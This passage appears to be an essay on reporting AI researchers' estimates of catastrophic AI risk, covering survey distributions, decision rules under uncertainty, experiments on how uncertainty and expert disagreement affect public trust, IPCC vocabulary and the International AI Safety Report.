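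They also argue that it is illegitimate for a democratic state to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models owes an explanation to the people who lose by it, and a median expert estimate of 5% doesn't provide one. They worry that people who treat extinction as almost infinitely bad can use any probability above zero to justify any policy.

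This is a strong case against treating a survey result as a measurement, but a weaker guide to what governments should do. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and say that these would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a restriction would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by putting the burden of proof on those who would restrict freedom. But governments often put it on the maker of a product, as they do with new medicines. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 68% wanted a formal review of advanced AI like the one for new drugs, and 20% preferred a light touch.

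Defenders of forecasting reply that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. A government that turns down the measure in the worked example is acting as if the risk is below 10%. If it says so, critics can ask for its reasons, but if it says only that the evidence is too uncertain, it can avoid defending any assumption. This is a good argument for stating the break-even figure, but stating it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. Governments also turn down measures for other reasons, such as doubting that they would work.

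Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees that one side has a star, but as many as four could. Someone asked for the probability of rolling a star might say one in three, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star. Most of the uncertainty about AI is like the three hidden sides. Lohn would therefore have policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

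The answers to Lohn's questions could distinguish between experts who give the same estimate. One expert might say 25% because a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe and the rest points against it. Another might say 25% while regarding 99.6% of the matter as unknown. More research is much more likely to change the second expert's mind, so the answers would help a government decide whether to wait for that research, but not what to do if it can't wait.

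The economist Charles Manski has long objected to what he calls "incredible certitude", exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. His examples include the single figures that the US Congressional Budget Office publishes for a bill's effect on the deficit over ten years. Manski wants analysts to publish the range of results that credible assumptions allow, and officials to choose using a rule that doesn't require a single probability.

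One such rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. In the worked example, adopting the measure wastes at most 1% of the stakes, which happens if the risk is zero. Rejecting it loses the most if the risk is at the top of the credible range, and that loss exceeds 1% of the stakes if the top of the range is above 20%. So a government following this rule should adopt the measure if it considers a risk above 20% credible.

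In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the upper end of the middle half of answers to the direct question was between 19% and 24%, almost exactly at the dividing line. An official who counts only that middle half could adopt or reject the measure, while one who counts every answer has to adopt it. Manski's approach avoids a false average, but choosing where the range should end reopens the argument about which experts to believe.

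### Disagreement as an excuse for delay

People who want action sometimes fear that emphasising disagreement will help those who oppose action. The debates over tobacco and global warming give them good reason. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way to compete with what the public knew about smoking and disease. In the early 2000s the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the centre of the debate about global warming. In both cases, the public kept hearing about a scientific dispute long after most of the relevant scientists had reached agreement.

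The tobacco industry is only a partial parallel to AI. Tobacco companies had to manufacture doubt because the evidence against them was strong, but surveys of AI researchers show real disagreement. A campaigner who hides that disagreement is making a false claim, which opponents can refute by quoting any of the surveys. The public might then distrust the campaigner's true claims, such as that researchers broadly support more work on AI safety.

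Officials who oppose regulation may also not need expert disagreement as an excuse. In September 2026, Trump and Michael talked about conspiracies, fear and China, not about a lack of agreement among researchers. The tactic could still appear later, and it would be more tempting with AI than with tobacco because experts really do disagree about AI risk.

Disagreement among experts would still not be enough to justify waiting. In the example with two equally likely risks, experts could hardly disagree more about the danger, yet adopting the measure at once is better on average than rejecting it. Anyone who cites disagreement as a reason to wait should have to say what they expect to learn by waiting and how much protection would be lost in the meantime.

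## How to report expert opinion so that the spread survives

An accurate sentence about what AI experts think is often only a few words longer than a misleading one, but it takes more checking. The steps below can be used to write such a sentence or to check someone else's.

1. Find the original survey and read the exact question. AI Impacts has put its 2023 questions and the anonymised answers online, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points out, so a journalist can work from the full distribution. If there is no survey behind a claim, name the people who made it instead of calling them "experts".
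2. Name the group, the number of people who answered that particular question, and the date they answered. For the Delphi study's 21.5% the number was at most 120, not 272.
3. State the outcome, the horizon and any condition. "Catastrophe" has meant anything from a $100 billion loss to the death of a tenth of humanity.
4. Give the median and a range of individual answers, such as the middle half. A 95% interval around an average is no substitute for that range.
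5. Give the share of respondents who hold each main view, on both sides of any threshold. A writer who reports how many said 10% or more should also report how many said less.
6. Give the main reason for the split. If nobody has studied it, say so.

### One claim at three lengths

After AI Impacts' 2023 survey, many headlines amounted to "Experts say there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity". But the question also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that many respondents may have had outcomes other than extinction in mind, in which case shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

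A headline could read:

> Surveyed AI researchers put risk of AI catastrophe anywhere from near zero to over 25%

This headline leaves out the date, the median and the definition of catastrophe. The answers cluster at the low end of the range, and readers may assume they are spread evenly, but that is a smaller mistake than believing that researchers agree on 5%. The word "surveyed" has to stay, because without it the headline would be a claim about the whole field.

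Two sentences leave room for the middle of the distribution:

> In October 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a survey question about the chance that AI will ever cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. About half put it at 5% or less, 47% put it at 10% or more, and at least a quarter put it at 19% or more.

The word "ever" makes clear that the question had no deadline. Without it, many readers would assume the researchers meant the next few decades. The summary still leaves out the response rate, so some readers will take the 1,321 to be typical of AI researchers. It also doesn't show how much the 47% depends on the question's wording.

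A full paragraph can deal with both problems:

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and about 15% of those it contacted replied. Of those who replied, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI will ever cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but 47% said 10% or more, and at least a quarter said 19% or more. On three similar questions, the share who said 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from very advanced AI more likely than bad ones. The published results don't show why respondents disagreed. In a separate project that year, sceptics mostly expected the world to go on changing slowly, while worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments about machines that outperform people.

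Even this leaves out who funded the survey and how respondents differed from people who didn't reply. Its explanation comes from 22 people who were not a sample of the 1,321, which is why it mentions a separate project. A writer who attributed that explanation to the respondents would be inventing a finding.

If there is room for only one qualification, it should be the spread of estimates. A reader can notice that the date or response rate is missing and ask for it, but cannot tell from "experts say 5%" that the experts disagreed.

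### What a range costs in trust

Journalists and scientists often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Others saw the estimate with either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning.

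The table gives the combined results of the four online experiments. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

| Compared with an estimate alone | Adding a numerical range | Adding a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

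An effect of −0.15 is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw no range would trust the number more about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For the verbal warning, the figure is about 65%.

In an experiment on the BBC site, some readers of a real article saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did. Disclosing uncertainty didn't increase trust in this experiment or the others.

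The word "estimated" on its own didn't make readers think a number was uncertain, so "an estimated 5% risk" conveys almost no uncertainty. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. People may therefore react similarly to "5%, with most answers between 4% and 6%" and "5%, with answers from near zero to over 25%", unless the writer adds that the second range is very wide.

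These experiments are reassuring about ranges for measured quantities, but an AI survey produces guesses about the future, which van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge people may find harder to accept. The ranges also differ in meaning, since the unemployment range shows how far a count might be off and a range of survey answers shows that the experts disagree. Separate research has examined how people react to expert disagreement.

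### What disagreement costs

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorted 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants by the kind of uncertainty people read about. Most of the negative effects came from experiments that presented experts or evidence as conflicting, and none of those experiments found an overall positive effect. Ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect.

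That contrast is probably overstated. The review counted significant results instead of combining effect sizes. It also attributed the negative effects in the van der Bles experiments to the verbal warnings alone, although the pooled effect of ranges on trust in the numbers was also slightly negative. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined effect sizes from 43 articles. Disagreement made people's attitudes slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.12), and so did technical uncertainty such as ranges (−0.15, from only three studies). Neither had a clear effect on credibility.

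Reporting disagreement seems to have a small negative effect that varies by subject. In an experiment with more than 2,200 people, Gustafson and Rice (2019) found that describing uncertainty usually made no significant difference. Disagreement had some small negative effects when the subject was climate change, but not when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. Comparisons between studies are rough, since *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counts 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies.

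A "negative effect" in this research usually means that people believed a message less or were less willing to act on it. That is bad for a vaccination campaign but not always for a reporter, because someone who thought that experts agreed on 5% *should* rely on that figure less after learning that they don't.

Writers may also be able to report disagreement with less loss of trust. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people trust a source less when half of the experts assert a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half deny it than when all of them agree that the matter is uncertain. A writer on AI can truthfully report some agreement that the outcome is uncertain. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome a chance above zero. "Most of the researchers surveyed thought the future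 could go either way, but they disagreed widely about the odds" is accurate and sounds less like a quarrel, but it would be misleading without the clause about the odds.

Readers also care who is disagreeing. In an experiment reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants trusted a dissenting scientist much less if their expertise was unrelated to the claim (an average rating of 3.39, against 5.52 for relevant expertise). A conflict of interest also lowered trust, but by less (3.96, against 4.95 without one). Giving a sceptic's or a worrier's field and employer therefore lets readers weigh the opinion themselves. It can also mislead them, because it is unclear what expertise is relevant to extinction from AI.

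Hiding uncertainty is also risky. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns of "negative sentiment if people end up feeling misled" by estimates that the media report as absolutes. This could easily happen with AI surveys, since anyone can look up the original answers. But none of these experiments showed people a distribution of experts' estimates of AI risk. A news site could run such an experiment by showing some readers the bare 5% and others the two-sentence summary, then asking both groups how much they trust the article and how much they think researchers agree.

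### The climate panel's vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has worked on a similar problem for decades. Its authors use two scales. One gives words a fixed numerical meaning, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The other expresses confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how good and how consistent the evidence is.

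Fixed meanings are much better than letting each reader decide what "likely" means, but readers don't always adopt them. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people reading sentences from IPCC reports commonly took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even with the definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers next to the words helped.

The confidence scale also hides differences, because "medium confidence" can mean that a few studies agree or that many studies conflict. A government needs to know which, since it might respond to the first by paying for more research and to the second by asking what the dispute is about. Authors can state evidence and agreement separately, and often do in the long chapters, but the single word is easier to quote.

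A third criticism is that aiming for consensus can push the most worrying possibilities out of the headline figures. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It excluded any future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow from this range because it didn't think the research could support an estimate. The report stated the exclusion, but the range was easy to quote without it. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist and IPCC author, argued with colleagues in *Science* that year that the panel should give such uncertainties as much prominence as the points of agreement. In 2021 the IPCC added to its main projections that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

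Writers on AI risk could copy that last step by reporting a central range and then, separately, what a minority fears and how strong its evidence is. The confidence scale would be less useful to them because the evidence on extinction from AI is limited and agreement is low. Every estimate would get "low confidence", whether it was 0.1% or 50%.

### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for AI is a series of reports that governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. An advisory panel had nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. IPCC authors have less freedom, because governments approve each report's summary line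 by line. The AI report also makes no policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*), so people who want opposite policies can work on it together.

The contributors are unusually mixed. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have long warned about advanced AI, but also Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take AI Impacts' survey.

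The series mostly records disagreement in words. In the first edition, from January 2025, the experts wrote that some of their colleagues thought it implausible that AI would escape human control within several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. In the 2026 edition, they wrote that economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate in the long run.

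This is better than an average because readers learn roughly what the different positions are. But "some" could mean 3% of experts or 60%, and three positions in one sentence look equally common. Campaigners on either side can quote whichever position suits them. The long list of names also makes it easy for a journalist to report that 100 experts "warn" of something many of them doubt.

The organisers could fix much of this with a short anonymous poll. They already have the contributors' addresses, so they could ask each contributor how likely we are to lose control of AI by a stated date, then print all the answers as a chart beside the text. The chart wouldn't represent the whole field, but it would show how much the assessment's contributors disagree.
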